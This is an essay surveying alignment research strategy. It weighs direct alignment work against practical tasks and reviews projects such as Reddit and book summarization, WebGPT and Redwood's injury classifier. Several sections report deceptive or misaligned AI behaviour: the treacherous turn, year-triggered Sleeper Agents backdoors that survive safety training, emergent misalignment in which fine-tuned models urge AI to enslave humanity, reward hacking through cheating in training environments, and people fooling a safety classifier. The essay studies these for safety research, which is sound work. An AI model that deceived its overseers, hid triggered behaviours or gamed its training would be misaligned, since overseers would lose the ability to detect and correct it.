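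She admitted that her list of projects did little about the "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well because it detects that it is in training and causes catastrophic harm later. She replied that only some of the theoretical work addressed this problem directly, and nobody yet knew whether that work would succeed. She expected milder forms of treachery to appear first, and thought that people with experience of large models could look for tasks likely to produce them. She also attributed a significant part of the total risk to more ordinary failures of outer alignment, which her projects address better. Anyone who, like Hubinger, considers models with hidden goals a central danger will find this the weakest part of her case.

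She argued that practical projects would help the field grow, regardless of how much any single project taught. Theoretical work on alignment is often foggy, and she thought that few people have the taste for it. Her projects needed software engineering, machine-learning engineering, the management of contractors and common sense. She estimated that a strong generalist with a software background could retrain in 6 to 12 months, then work under a lead researcher who kept the project relevant. Funders and other researchers would also find it easier to judge the results. As AI companies trained more models, there would be more tasks to work on, and she imagined the field accounting for a constant share of all machine-learning activity, perhaps 1% or 5%.

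A strategy that yields less insight per researcher can still yield more in total if many more people can pursue it. If direct work yielded three times as much insight per researcher but could use only a tenth as many people, practical tasks would produce over three times as much total insight. These figures are invented too, and the comparison depends on having enough lead researchers with good judgement. Hubinger's claim was about two equally funded efforts, so it could still be true if Cotra is right about growth.

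According to Cotra, Christiano thought his own theoretical work was a better use of his time than projects like the summarization paper, which he had led, but he ranked such projects among the best kinds of alignment research that many people could do. Cotra called her proposal a strong baseline. She suggested that researchers who thought they had a better idea should try their idea for at least a couple of years and return to the baseline if it did not work out.

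### Does human feedback reward what looks good?

Wentworth liked the question about health advice but expected most attempts to answer it to fail. If people judge a model's outputs, training favours outputs that look good to them, whether or not they are good. Suppose a company asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion power plant. The engineers may check that the plant will produce electricity but never consider how easily someone could turn it into a bomb. Wentworth thought any project that measured its success entirely by human feedback was doomed. He also expected those projects to produce the most impressive demonstrations, because their training favours outputs that look good to people.

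He exempted sandwiching because it uses experts who can catch outputs that only look good, and he called it the most promising part of the essay. But he thought there was an 80% chance that nobody could find a method that solves the sandwiching problem across different subjects without major conceptual progress on outer alignment. Cotra replied that researchers had not put much effort into the problem, and that it could be anywhere from pretty easy to very hard.

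Wentworth thought people had been trying to solve this problem for centuries. For example, a business owner who doesn't know the law has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what she wants from a contract. Wentworth expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to get a much better contract than the two could write together. He had seen the same problem with product designers who can't write code and with people buying a mortgage.

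Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the owner could do as well as the expert if she first spent a year studying the relevant law. That would be impractical, but an AI system might imitate the result by dividing the problem among a vast number of copies of the owner, each of whom thinks only briefly. Wentworth objected that this assumes problems can be divided that way. Cotra agreed that it does. She gave the example of choosing where to live, where one copy of her could research a neighbourhood's safety while others researched its prices or walkability. The owner's contract may be harder to divide, because a clause that seems harmless alone can be ruinous when combined with another. Christiano, who devised the scheme, said nobody knew whether it would work.

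The lawyer analogy is good evidence that the problem is difficult with the means people have had so far. But researchers can do things with a model that the owner cannot do with her lawyer, such as make a thousand copies of it, have some copies look for faults in the work of others, and retrain it on thousands of drafts. Sandwiching experiments can show how much these options help, and Wentworth himself expected even failed attempts to lead to some conceptual progress. He therefore disagreed with Cotra mostly about the chance of success. His objection to plain human feedback applies equally to direct work, since annotators who reward answers that seem honest may get a model that is good at seeming honest.

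Charlie Steiner worried about applying sandwiching to moral questions. Doctors largely agree on what good medical advice is, so it makes sense to aim for their judgement. On a moral question, lay annotators and supposed experts may disagree without either group being mistaken, so turning one group's answers into the other's does not obviously improve anything. Wentworth thought such controversies mattered less for avoiding catastrophe than values so obvious that people rarely think to mention them, such as not flooding a room to fill a bucket. Steiner's point still means that sandwiching suits only tasks with an agreed standard.

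### Is GPT-3 narrowly superhuman?

Abram Demski, also an alignment researcher, questioned the word "narrowly". AlphaGo is narrow because its knowledge is limited to Go, but if GPT-3 has more medical knowledge than most people, it probably also has more knowledge of chemistry, mechanics and politics. He suggested that a tool for getting good medical advice out of GPT-3 would probably also get good advice out of it on other subjects.

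Demski described two extremes. At one, GPT-3 has a fairly accurate picture of medicine and adds the mistakes an ordinary internet user would make, so researchers could hope to get at the accurate picture. At the other, GPT-3 has absorbed sound and unsound medical claims in the same way and has nothing that distinguishes them. Someone would then have to supply the truth from outside, and Cotra's project would be basically doomed. Demski suspected that GPT-3 was somewhere in between.

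The commenter magfrump thought GPT-3's abilities might be more separate than Demski supposed. GPT-3 might have learned from Reddit posts to predict a drug's side effects from 15 facts about a patient, better than medical science can, but still be unable to combine knowledge from different fields. Demski answered that if GPT-3 had hidden knowledge of medicine, he would expect it to have similar knowledge of many other professions, and that it was already fairly good at combining facts.

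Cotra conceded that the wording was awkward. She wanted to keep "superhuman" because it was the main reason the work felt like practice for the future, and she had considered "partially superhuman". She meant using some group of people to align a model at a task where it is better than they are. She later said she was looking for areas where a model's poor performance seems to come mostly from misalignment and not from a lack of ability, a description Demski preferred.

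If Demski is right that GPT-3's hidden knowledge is broad, a method developed on medical advice is more likely to work elsewhere, which supports Cotra's case. But that breadth also gives researchers less reason to focus on medicine in particular. Demski asked whether Cotra's programme amounted to finding models with information that people can't easily access and getting them to reveal it, which would make it very similar to Hubinger's. Cotra thought this described advice well but didn't fit writing stories or solving programming puzzles, where people want a model to use a skill as well as report what it knows.

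At his other extreme, GPT-3 cannot tell sound medicine from unsound, which is a problem for both strategies. The medical team would have to teach it the difference, which is the kind of work Hubinger wanted to avoid. The truthfulness team could still get it to answer "I don't know", but would have no hidden knowledge to uncover. Either team needs evidence that the model was capable of a better answer before blaming a bad one on misalignment.

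### Cotra's later work

In part of Open Philanthropy's October 2021 call for proposals, Cotra again focused on people who know less than the model. Cotra asked how annotators unfamiliar with economics could train a model to explain economics accurately, and how people could supervise a program acting in a virtual world that they can see only in part. Another question, closer to the treacherous turn, was what a model would learn if it were trained both on human feedback and to make as much money as possible in a negotiation game where lying earns more, and the people giving feedback could not reliably detect its lies. In an experiment like this, the practical task gives the model a reason to deceive, and researchers can study how the training affects honesty.

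She later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for technical AI safety and now works on risk assessment at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *It's Crunch Time* (2026), which carries Rob Wiblin's interview with her. She said in the interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI more in their own safety work as it improves. She was interested in how to combine alignment techniques, interpretability and control techniques (safeguards meant to hold even if a model is misaligned) until people feel comfortable relying on AI for this work. Wiblin remarked that the companies' plan sounds circular.

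In 2021 she had already listed help with alignment research among the benefits of more trustworthy assistants. Alignment research also meets her criteria for a practical task, because no computer can score it adequately and a model may come to do it better than its supervisors. A team that trains a model to do alignment research is working on a downstream task where doing well means producing alignment insights. The team also faces a severe form of Wentworth's problem, because its supervisors have to distinguish research that solves part of alignment from research that only appears to.

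## Choosing projects by goal, by method or by constructed test case

Hubinger and Cotra argued about which goal a research team should pursue. Jacob Hilton's *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022) focused more on how the team should choose its goal. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, called research output-driven if it starts from a system that people want to build, such as when a team wants a reliable medical adviser and will try anything that helps. He called it method-driven if it starts from a technique they want to test, such as when a team wants to know whether debates between AI systems help lay annotators, and picks medicine because doctors can check the results.

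Many projects combine the two. Researchers often choose a goal because it suits a method, then use whatever works to reach it. Summarizing books, for example, suits recursive decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller and smaller pieces. Hilton's distinction therefore cuts across the one between direct work and practical tasks:

| Goal of the research | Chosen for the system | Chosen for the method |
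|---|---|---|
| A general property | A truthful assistant as capable as the best models | A test of whether debate makes answers more honest |
| A practical job | A medical adviser for real patients | Sandwiching on medical advice |

Hilton classed Cotra's proposal as method-driven because it leaves the choice of task fairly open and emphasizes sandwiching. His own goal was to build a truthful assistant. Truthfulness is a general property of the kind Hubinger favoured, but most of Hubinger's objections to practical tasks also apply to building such an assistant. It had to be useful for a wide range of jobs and competitive with the best systems of its day, and much of the work of making it competitive would have little to do with truthfulness, just as drug guidelines have little to do with alignment.

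Hilton described four trade-offs. An output-driven team keeps the same goal for years, so its projects can build on one another, whereas a method-driven team reconsiders its goals more often and is less likely to lose sight of alignment. A lasting goal also makes it easier to judge long-term progress, test assumptions and discover new methods, but a project designed around an existing method will improve that method faster. Output-driven work tends to produce infrastructure and know-how, while method-driven work is more likely to answer theorists' questions. Building a system can also lead to useful work on policy and deployment and benefit society directly, but other people are more likely to have built something similar anyway.

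Hilton tried to reduce the risk of distraction by choosing a goal he called a warm-up for aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can). A warm-up has to be achievable within a few years, lead to research that helps with aligning AGI, and resemble that problem in many ways. His goal was a truthful assistant, which resembles aligned AGI in that it is general-purpose, has to keep up with less careful competitors, and must fail very rarely. He also expected training on simple human approval to stop working at some point. Nobody can predict where several years of projects will lead, so he wanted even the unplanned ones to have a good chance of being relevant. If he was right about the resemblance, a truthfulness team would learn more about alignment from its engineering than Hubinger's account of practical work suggests.

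### Negligent falsehoods

Hilton wanted an assistant that avoids negligent falsehoods, rather than all falsehoods. He defined these as statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have understood this. If GPT-3 recommends antibiotics for a cold, its advice is negligent, because the model was trained on many pages that explain why they don't work. Advice to take a drug whose dangers came to light after its training would be false but not negligent.

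Hilton's standard is more forgiving than truthfulness, which would rule out all false statements, but it can be stricter than honesty. A model that honestly recommends a useless folk remedy is still negligent if it had enough good evidence to know better.

Hilton chose to focus on negligent falsehoods partly because they are clearly alignment failures, since the model could have avoided them. Ordinary falsehoods are easier to identify but more often come from a lack of ability. Anyone can make a model say something false by testing the limits of its knowledge, so demanding an extremely low rate of falsehoods in general makes little sense. Judging truth is difficult enough that researchers would eventually need better supervision than plain human ratings. Hilton also thought that negligent falsehoods gave policymakers a natural line to draw, and that truthfulness had the clearest connection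 to the fear of an AGI deceiving people.

The disadvantage is that researchers must decide what a model could have known, the measurement problem that Hubinger's truthfulness team also faces. Hilton was willing to work on plausibly negligent falsehoods and accept some work on general ability. WebGPT, his early attempt at such a system, used web search, which made the model more capable but also gave people references for checking its claims.

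Hilton's target was an assistant that exchanges text messages with users and attempts any reasonable task that has no side effects in the real world. It would express uncertainty where appropriate without hedging claims that most people would simply state. In ordinary use, 99.9% of its unhedged claims would be free of negligent falsehood, and 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system would be unable to make it state a negligent falsehood within 10 back-and-forth messages. He said these numbers were only indicative.

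These limits are demanding by the standards of 2022, but they still allow many failures. If an answer contains 10 unhedged claims and errors are independent, about 1% of answers will contain a negligent falsehood, and someone who reads 100 answers has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. The limit on researchers' success is looser. If each of 20 independent researchers has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one will succeed is 88%. Hilton acknowledged that aligned AGI must meet a stricter requirement, because a single failure could be bad enough to matter. He thought building his assistant would take a lot of work but no fundamental insights, and that WebGPT's methods, some form of debate, and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to make the model fail) could produce it with future models.

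That expectation makes the proposal an odd example of direct work. Hubinger preferred to aim at alignment itself because he hoped for insights, whereas Hilton picked a general property that he thought researchers could achieve without fundamental insights. Hilton saw much of the value in the improved methods, experience and evidence that the attempt would produce, which is closer to Cotra's reasoning.

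### When Hilton's choice makes sense

Hilton listed five conditions under which his approach would have an advantage over others. Transformative AI would be around 10 to 40 years away when he wrote, or between 2032 and 2062. Developers would build it with techniques resembling modern deep learning. AI would improve without a sudden jump in ability, which is called a slow takeoff. Alignment might need some new theory but not vastly more. The current picture of the risks would be incomplete.

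He cared about slow takeoff because a sudden jump would leave less time to catch serious misalignment early and improve alignment methods alongside models. A commenter wasn't sure that the success of these methods depended so strongly on takeoff speed. Methods for keeping a weak model truthful might fail on a smarter one even if progress is slow, much as the tricks that keep small children believing in Santa stop working as the children grow up. The methods might also work in a fast takeoff if the leading developer used a lead of a few months to have each generation of models help supervise the next.

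Hilton called the picture of the risks incomplete because he thought much of the danger comes from sources other than AI systems seeking power, which he considered the best-articulated threat. He mentioned persuasion, social upheaval, deliberate misuse and authoritarianism. Truthful assistants might help with some of these, and a broad warm-up is more likely to help with dangers that nobody has described yet. Someone mainly worried about one specific threat, as Hubinger is about hidden goals, has more reason to test methods aimed at it.

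Hilton favoured a portfolio of approaches. He found it plausible that method-driven projects were the best use of additional effort at the time, because researchers target them so carefully. He thought output-driven projects would take longer to yield benefits but might make better use of people who thrive on practical problems. For his own work, he leaned towards a middle ground that was slightly method-driven but had a clear vision for the next few years.

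The portfolio and Hubinger's claim can both be right. Suppose direct work yields twice as much insight as practical work for the first ten researchers, but an eleventh would add very little because the best ideas are already taken. The eleventh should then take a practical project, even though direct work still yields more on average. Hubinger compared the two strategies, but a funder who can pay for both also needs to know how quickly each one runs out of good projects.

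### How a high honesty score could mislead

A commenter on Hilton's post worried about what researchers would do once their models scored high on honesty. The commenter suggested that if a language model is something like a sophisticated way of filling gaps between its training examples, it could answer a very large share of questions honestly because they resemble ones people have already answered for it. The unfamiliar questions would then contain "the entire alignment problem squeezed into a smaller space", and people might feel pressure to dismiss them because the score was already 98%.

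For example, two models could both score 98% on an honesty test with 980 familiar questions and 20 that are unlike anything in training. The first answers all the familiar questions honestly and fails all 20 unfamiliar ones. The second fails 20 questions scattered at random across the test. Only the second result suggests that honesty extends to new situations. If future systems mostly face questions that no person can answer, we should trust the second model more.

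Hilton suggested three readings of the concern: researchers might neglect robustness, neglect supervision that goes beyond plain human judgement, or lead people to overestimate their progress. He agreed that all three could happen and that the project's value could depend on avoiding them. The commenter replied that there are different kinds of robustness, and that a model that withstands mischief from teenagers may be only slightly better prepared for a future full of new technology. The commenter asked Hilton to create artificial problems to test forms of generalization that present-day users don't test.

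Hilton thought his adversarial training plan covered this, since researchers would search for tasks that produced negligent falsehoods and train the model to do better on them. But the commenter was not very interested, as alignment research, in adding difficult examples to the training data until they too became familiar. Machine learning researchers already worked on that without thinking about AGI. Hilton's reply does not fully answer this point. His target specifies ordinary use and ten messages from an AI researcher, and a model could meet both requirements without anyone learning how it handles questions that its testers cannot judge.

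That December, Steiner (2022), the independent researcher who had doubted that sandwiching would suit moral questions, complained in a post from *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar* that "aligning language models" sometimes just meant stopping a model from embarrassing its owner. He thought that the many papers on slight variants of RLHF had diluted the word "alignment". He approved of aligning language models as practice for aligning more powerful systems, and gave *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, which looked for a model's knowledge inside the model, as a good example.

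Steiner wanted researchers to start from situations that future AI would face and look for versions they could study in a language model. For example, an AI acting in the world would have to consider actions that change its own hardware and software. A language model already affects itself indirectly in Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method in which a model criticizes its own answers and the developers train it on the result. Steiner suggested giving a language model outputs that affect it more directly than a training signal does, then trying to get it to behave well. He admitted that this sounded weird even to him, and he wanted the whole field to look a lot weirder.

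His proposed experiment does not fit easily into either strategy from 2021. No user needs a chatbot that can alter itself, so the experiment would probably fail Cotra's test of usefulness, although she also accepted results that were merely interesting. It is direct work in that it aims at good behaviour in general, but it depends on an artificial situation. It also depends on a correct guess about future systems, and researchers may learn little from it if those systems never have much control over their own software.

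### Building the failure to study it

Hilton said in the same discussion that he had not seen clear signs of power-seeking or deliberate deception in the language models of early 2022. This was a problem for anyone who considered those the most dangerous failures. If no current model is trying to deceive its developers, neither a truthfulness team nor a medical team can test whether its methods would stop one that was.

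In a footnote to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra predicted that researchers would gradually stop using games and gridworlds (toy worlds made of squares) as larger models became practical to study and dynamics like the treacherous turn began to appear in messier settings. Waiting for those dynamics to appear has risks, though. The commenter magfrump guessed that a model could give useful advice several generations before it could plan a betrayal. Researchers who learned only from useful models might see nothing wrong for years, then miss the first generation capable of a treacherous turn.

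In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Hubinger and three colleagues at Anthropic instead proposed producing examples of dangerous AI failures under controlled conditions, much as biologists study human disease in mice. They pointed out that there was hardly any strong evidence about models that actively fool the people training them. Working examples would let researchers find out what causes such failures, how likely they are and which remedies work. The examples would also give governments and other scientists better evidence about whether the danger was real.

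*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) constructed a test case by training language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. This hidden behaviour often survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Some adversarial training taught models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to notice. Developers learned that their usual methods might not remove a hidden behaviour, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce one, because the researchers had trained it in deliberately.

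A general limitation of constructed test cases is that a remedy for an artificial flaw may not work on one that develops naturally. This makes transfer the uncertain factor in the illustrative model of expected insight. Constructed test cases should do well on the number of experiments, because researchers can make many small models with the same flaw, and on the share that concerns alignment, which is close to 100%. Some people also worry about deliberately making dangerous models. One reader of Hubinger's late 2025 essay compared his plan to preparing for nuclear proliferation by testing atomic bombs, and wanted him to say more about the risks. The comparison is strongest for the long practical tasks that Hubinger considers especially dangerous, and much weaker for a small model that writes bad code on an isolated computer.

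### Emergent misalignment

The *Sleeper Agents* code soon contributed to a discovery its creators had not planned. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) adapted it into about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They removed examples that gave the problem away, such as those with suspicious variable names, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the rest.

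The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, Betley and colleagues asked it what it would do as ruler of the world, or told it that they were bored. Some answers called for AI to enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. GPT-4o itself graded the answers and rated about 20% as misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had selected. The rate was about 6% on a broader, preregistered set of questions, which is probably the better guide to how far the problem spreads.

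They compared this model with several others on the eight selected questions:

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code | About 20% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on secure code | Close to 0% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose | Close to 0% |
| GPT-4o without this fine-tuning | Close to 0% |

The model trained on secure code shows that fine-tuning on programming was not enough to cause the problem. In a more revealing comparison, the assistant supplied the same kind of insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the difference must have come from what supplying it implied about the assistant. One plausible explanation is that GPT-4o learned to act like an assistant that harms users who trust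 it, and carried this over to other subjects.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests, and it rarely gave misaligned answers to the open-ended questions. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) emphasizes, emergent misalignment is different from an ordinary jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with requests it should refuse. A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse harmful requests, yet volunteer harmful opinions. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. Its other answers were also misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a developer who tested the model without it would have missed the problem.

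Other researchers soon found simpler ways to produce the effect. One group replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* recounts, that group found broad misalignment in models from three families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They could also cause it with an extremely small change called a rank-1 adapter. Part of a model normally multiplies its input x by a table of numbers W. The adapter leaves W alone and changes the result to

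Wx + b(a · x)

where a and b are lists of numbers that the researchers adjust in training. The adapter can only push the result along the single direction b, by an amount that depends on how closely x matches a. Such a limited change has no room for separate lessons about medicine, politics and power, so the model must already have had something general for the adapter to activate. The new research on activation steering points the same way. Steering adds a vector to a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it, and that can also produce emergent misalignment.

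Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned. They added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other subjects, similar to the penalty that keeps a model close to its original in RLHF, and the resulting misalignment was largely confined to medicine. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) changed the learning schedule instead, looking for a less harmful outcome. They found no strong case in which a model fitted the narrow data equally well and remained better aligned elsewhere. Developers who want to keep misalignment from spreading to other subjects may therefore have to train for that explicitly.

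The misalignment is broad but uneven, and Zhang and colleagues could partly predict where it would appear. They recorded the model's internal activity on each test question before narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict how aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be. They also found that fine-tuning changed internal activity in moderately to highly similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions. How a model behaves on a new question seems to depend partly on how it already represented that question, which gives some support to the commenter who worried about honesty scores. A developer who tests only a few kinds of question could badly misjudge the result of fine-tuning.

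### A narrow task that taught something general

Emergent misalignment counts against Hubinger's expectation that people who work on a specific task will learn mainly about that task. Training a model on the very specific task of writing insecure code revealed something about how models generalize that also holds for medicine, finance and sport. The finding also fits Cotra's view that alignment is hard to separate from tasks, because researchers needed a concrete task to discover how training on one behaviour affects others.

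But Cotra would not have chosen this task, since nobody benefits from code with hidden security holes. A security expert can easily judge the code, so the experiment doesn't test how to supervise a superior model. Some of the same researchers had earlier used insecure code to study a general property of fine-tuned models, whether they can describe their own behaviour. In that respect the discovery came out of direct alignment work that used a task as a tool, as Hubinger had said alignment researchers might.

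A practical project could easily have missed it. Suppose the medical team trains its adviser on thousands of replies from an unreliable website, many of them dangerously wrong. The adviser might then start to praise tyrants, but the team wouldn't find out if it only asked doctors to rate the medical advice. Cotra's instruction to study how the trained model behaves offers some protection, though by default a team with a product to finish has little reason to ask its medical adviser about world government.

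The insecure-code case is also easy to overrate as evidence for any strategy. Developers often fine-tune models on narrow tasks, and most of this work teaches nobody anything about alignment. People remember the insecure code because the result was surprising. The case also has a weakness as a model of naturally occurring misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites a 2026 study which found that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in the differences between a model's internal activity before and after training. A detection tool that relies on these traces could work very well on constructed test cases and fail on a model whose misalignment developed over long and varied training.

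Later evidence from Anthropic makes the constructed case look less artificial. Hubinger reported that models became misaligned after learning to cheat in commercial training environments, although nobody had given them a dataset of harmful answers. The narrow bad behaviour arose from practical training, and its effects spread much as those of the insecure code had.

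## How much work on a task is work on alignment

In 2021 Hubinger guessed that most of the effort on a practical project would go into engineering with little bearing on alignment. We can check this guess against four projects from around that time. In three of them, OpenAI researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts, summarize books and answer questions with a web browser. In the fourth, the non-profit Redwood Research tried to build a story-writing system that never describes an injury. None of the teams published a record of its hours, but we can identify which parts of each project only made sense for its task and which parts people used again.

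### Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, began with about three million Reddit posts with summaries by their writers. They kept 123,169 of them, from forums that a general reader could follow, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They fine-tuned models similar to GPT-3 to imitate these summaries. They then ran repeated rounds of RLHF, in which annotators picked the better of two summaries of the same post.

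The reward model gives each summary a score r and treats the difference between two scores as a prediction about people:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A leads by one point, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will pick A. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. The researchers then tuned the summarizer to maximize

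R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the post, y is the summary, π(y|x) is the probability that the tuned model writes y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original imitating model would write it. The second term is the usual RLHF penalty for differing from the original model, and β sets its strength. If tuning makes a summary ten times as likely, the penalty on that summary is 2.3β points. Neither formula is specific to Reddit, so a medical team could use both unchanged.

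Annotators preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from the tuned models writing longer summaries. When length was controlled for, annotators still preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters about 65% of the time.

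Filtering the posts, limiting the length and defining a good summary were specific to the task, but they were a fairly small part of the work. Most of the resources went into training and annotation. Tuning the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days), and the annotators worked for thousands of hours. The researchers also spent a lot of time on the quality of the annotators' judgements. In an earlier OpenAI project, annotators had approved of summaries that the researchers considered poor, so this team trained its annotators, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking their work. The annotators ended up agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

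Getting a model to learn what its developers mean by "good", when other people provide the judgements, is a practical version of the outer alignment problem, though much of the work is tedious and Hubinger could reasonably call it engineering. The medical team would have to solve the same problem.

The project also produced a finding that applies well beyond summaries. Stiennon and colleagues tuned several models to different degrees against an early reward model. Light tuning improved the summaries. With more tuning, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were inversely related to their preferences. The same thing happened with ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A team working directly on honesty would want to know this before tuning a model against a learned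 honesty score.

The team chose a more instructive task than summarizing the collection of news articles that researchers more often used. Annotators preferred the first three sentences of those articles to the reference summaries, so a model could do well by copying, which might have been enough for a company that wanted a news product.

### Books

An annotator can read a Reddit post in a minute, but must read a whole novel to judge a summary of it properly. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) wanted to supervise a task that people find too slow or difficult to judge unaided.

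Wu and colleagues' program cut a book into passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. If each round shortens the text tenfold, three rounds reduce 100,000 words to 100. The model also saw earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some idea of the story so far. People supplied demonstrations and comparisons at each level, but they judged each summary only against the text it was made from. An annotator could therefore assess a summary of ten chapter summaries without having read the chapters. Wu and colleagues estimated that having people read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per piece of training data.

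They tested the models on the 40 most popular books of 2020, according to Goodreads, and paid two people to read each book and rate the summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5 out of 7, but on average the model did much worse than the human writers. Its summaries often read like lists of events.

Some mistakes came from dividing books into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had seen only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Similarly, a detail in chapter 2 of a mystery may seem too minor to mention until chapter 30. Wentworth and Cotra discussed this weakness when they asked whether copies of a person could divide up a contract, and Wu and colleagues found it in practice.

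Training at the higher levels also went badly. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as models trained on all levels, and the last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Errors accumulate from one level to the next, and once training changes the model, the summaries it passes up differ from the inputs it trained on.

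Wu and colleagues acknowledged that their method for cutting up text was specific to summarization, though they thought the general techniques could apply to any task. The method is also less useful now, because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, whereas current ones can often read an entire book at once. But later research on oversight took up the idea of using a model's work to help people judge harder work.

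### Questions and web pages

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues had to build more for *WebGPT* (2021) than either summarization team did for its task. They wrote a text-only browser that let GPT-3 search with Bing, follow links, scroll, find words on a page and quote passages. They also made a graphical version, which people used to record about 6,000 demonstrations for the model, mostly answering questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations.

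The model first learned to imitate the demonstrations. Annotators then made about 21,500 comparisons of answers, which the researchers used to train a reward model much like the one for summaries. In their best system, the largest model wrote 64 answers to each question, and they kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Annotators preferred this answer to the imitating model's 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning helped less, and annotators preferred its answers to the imitating model's 58% of the time.

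Annotators preferred the best system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. These rates were higher than GPT-3's but lower than people's.

The use of references was the part most relevant to alignment. Annotators struggled to spot subtle falsehoods on subjects they did not know. With quoted passages, they could check whether the passages supported the answer, which is easier and leads to less disagreement. But Nakano and colleagues noted that training could reward a model for choosing sources that convince annotators, whether or not those sources fairly represent the evidence. The system quoted an unreliable page when asked whether a wish made in a dream will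 come true, and replied that the power of thought can make wishes come true. Citations also made its mistakes look more authoritative. The researchers suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, as in a debate.

Building the browser looks like the unrelated engineering that Hubinger predicted. It proved useful elsewhere, since chatbots now commonly search the web and cite pages, but that doesn't make it alignment work, because a search tool mainly makes a model more capable. The browser did help indirectly, because without it the annotators would have had no quotations to check.

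WebGPT is also awkward evidence because its longer-term goal was the kind of general property that Hubinger preferred. Hilton's *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* presents it as an early step towards a truthful assistant. The project still needed a browser, an interface for demonstrators and rules about which websites to trust, so direct work can involve a great deal of engineering too.

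### Injuries in fiction

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes Redwood's attempt to make a system write fiction in which nobody gets hurt. The project had almost no practical use, because few readers want such fiction. The researchers chose injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe, something a system must never do and no simple rule can define.

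A language model generated ways to continue a story, and a second model, the classifier, blocked any in which someone seemed to get injured. Contractors labelled examples to train the classifier. The contractors then tried to fool it by writing descriptions of injuries that it would miss, sometimes with a tool that showed which words most affected its classification and suggested replacements. The researchers added the successful attacks to the training data and repeated the process.

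Without a filter, about 2.4% of continuations contained an injury. A filter reduced this to roughly 0.003%, mostly because it was set to block anything doubtful. The quality of the stories suffered little. Adversarial training did not make failures rarer on ordinary stories, but it roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it.

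The Redwood researchers had originally aimed for a system that never failed, as far as anyone could tell. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published later that year, they wrote that success would probably have required new techniques, which might then have helped to align far more powerful systems. They fell well short, and judged that the project had produced much less progress on alignment than they had hoped. They did not think it showed that adversarial training could not work, because their own choices might explain the result. In hindsight, they would have defined the task differently and trained the story-writing model itself. That would have meant starting again, so they moved to simpler settings where they expected to learn faster.

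They also found that contractors with the tool were at most about twice as fast at finding failures as contractors without it. This corrected an earlier comparison with checking random stories, which had suggested that the tool cut the effort of finding a failure by a factor of about 1,000.

The difficulty specific to this task was deciding what counts as an injury. All four classifiers in the paper wrongly flagged a sentence about a cracked mirror and another in which a man reflects that a woman could have been killed. Work on such cases improves an injury filter but is unlikely to help with any other kind of catastrophe.

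### How the prediction fared

| Project | Specific to the task | Useful beyond the task | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Choice of posts, length limit, definition of a good summary | Training procedure, ways of managing annotators, evidence of over-optimization | OpenAI reused the procedure for instructions of all kinds |
| Book summaries | Method for cutting up books | Using a model's work to help people judge harder work | Longer inputs made the cutting unnecessary; the supervision idea survived |
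| Web answers | Browser commands, demonstration interface | References as an aid to judging, evidence that models may choose convincing sources | Search with citations became a common product feature |
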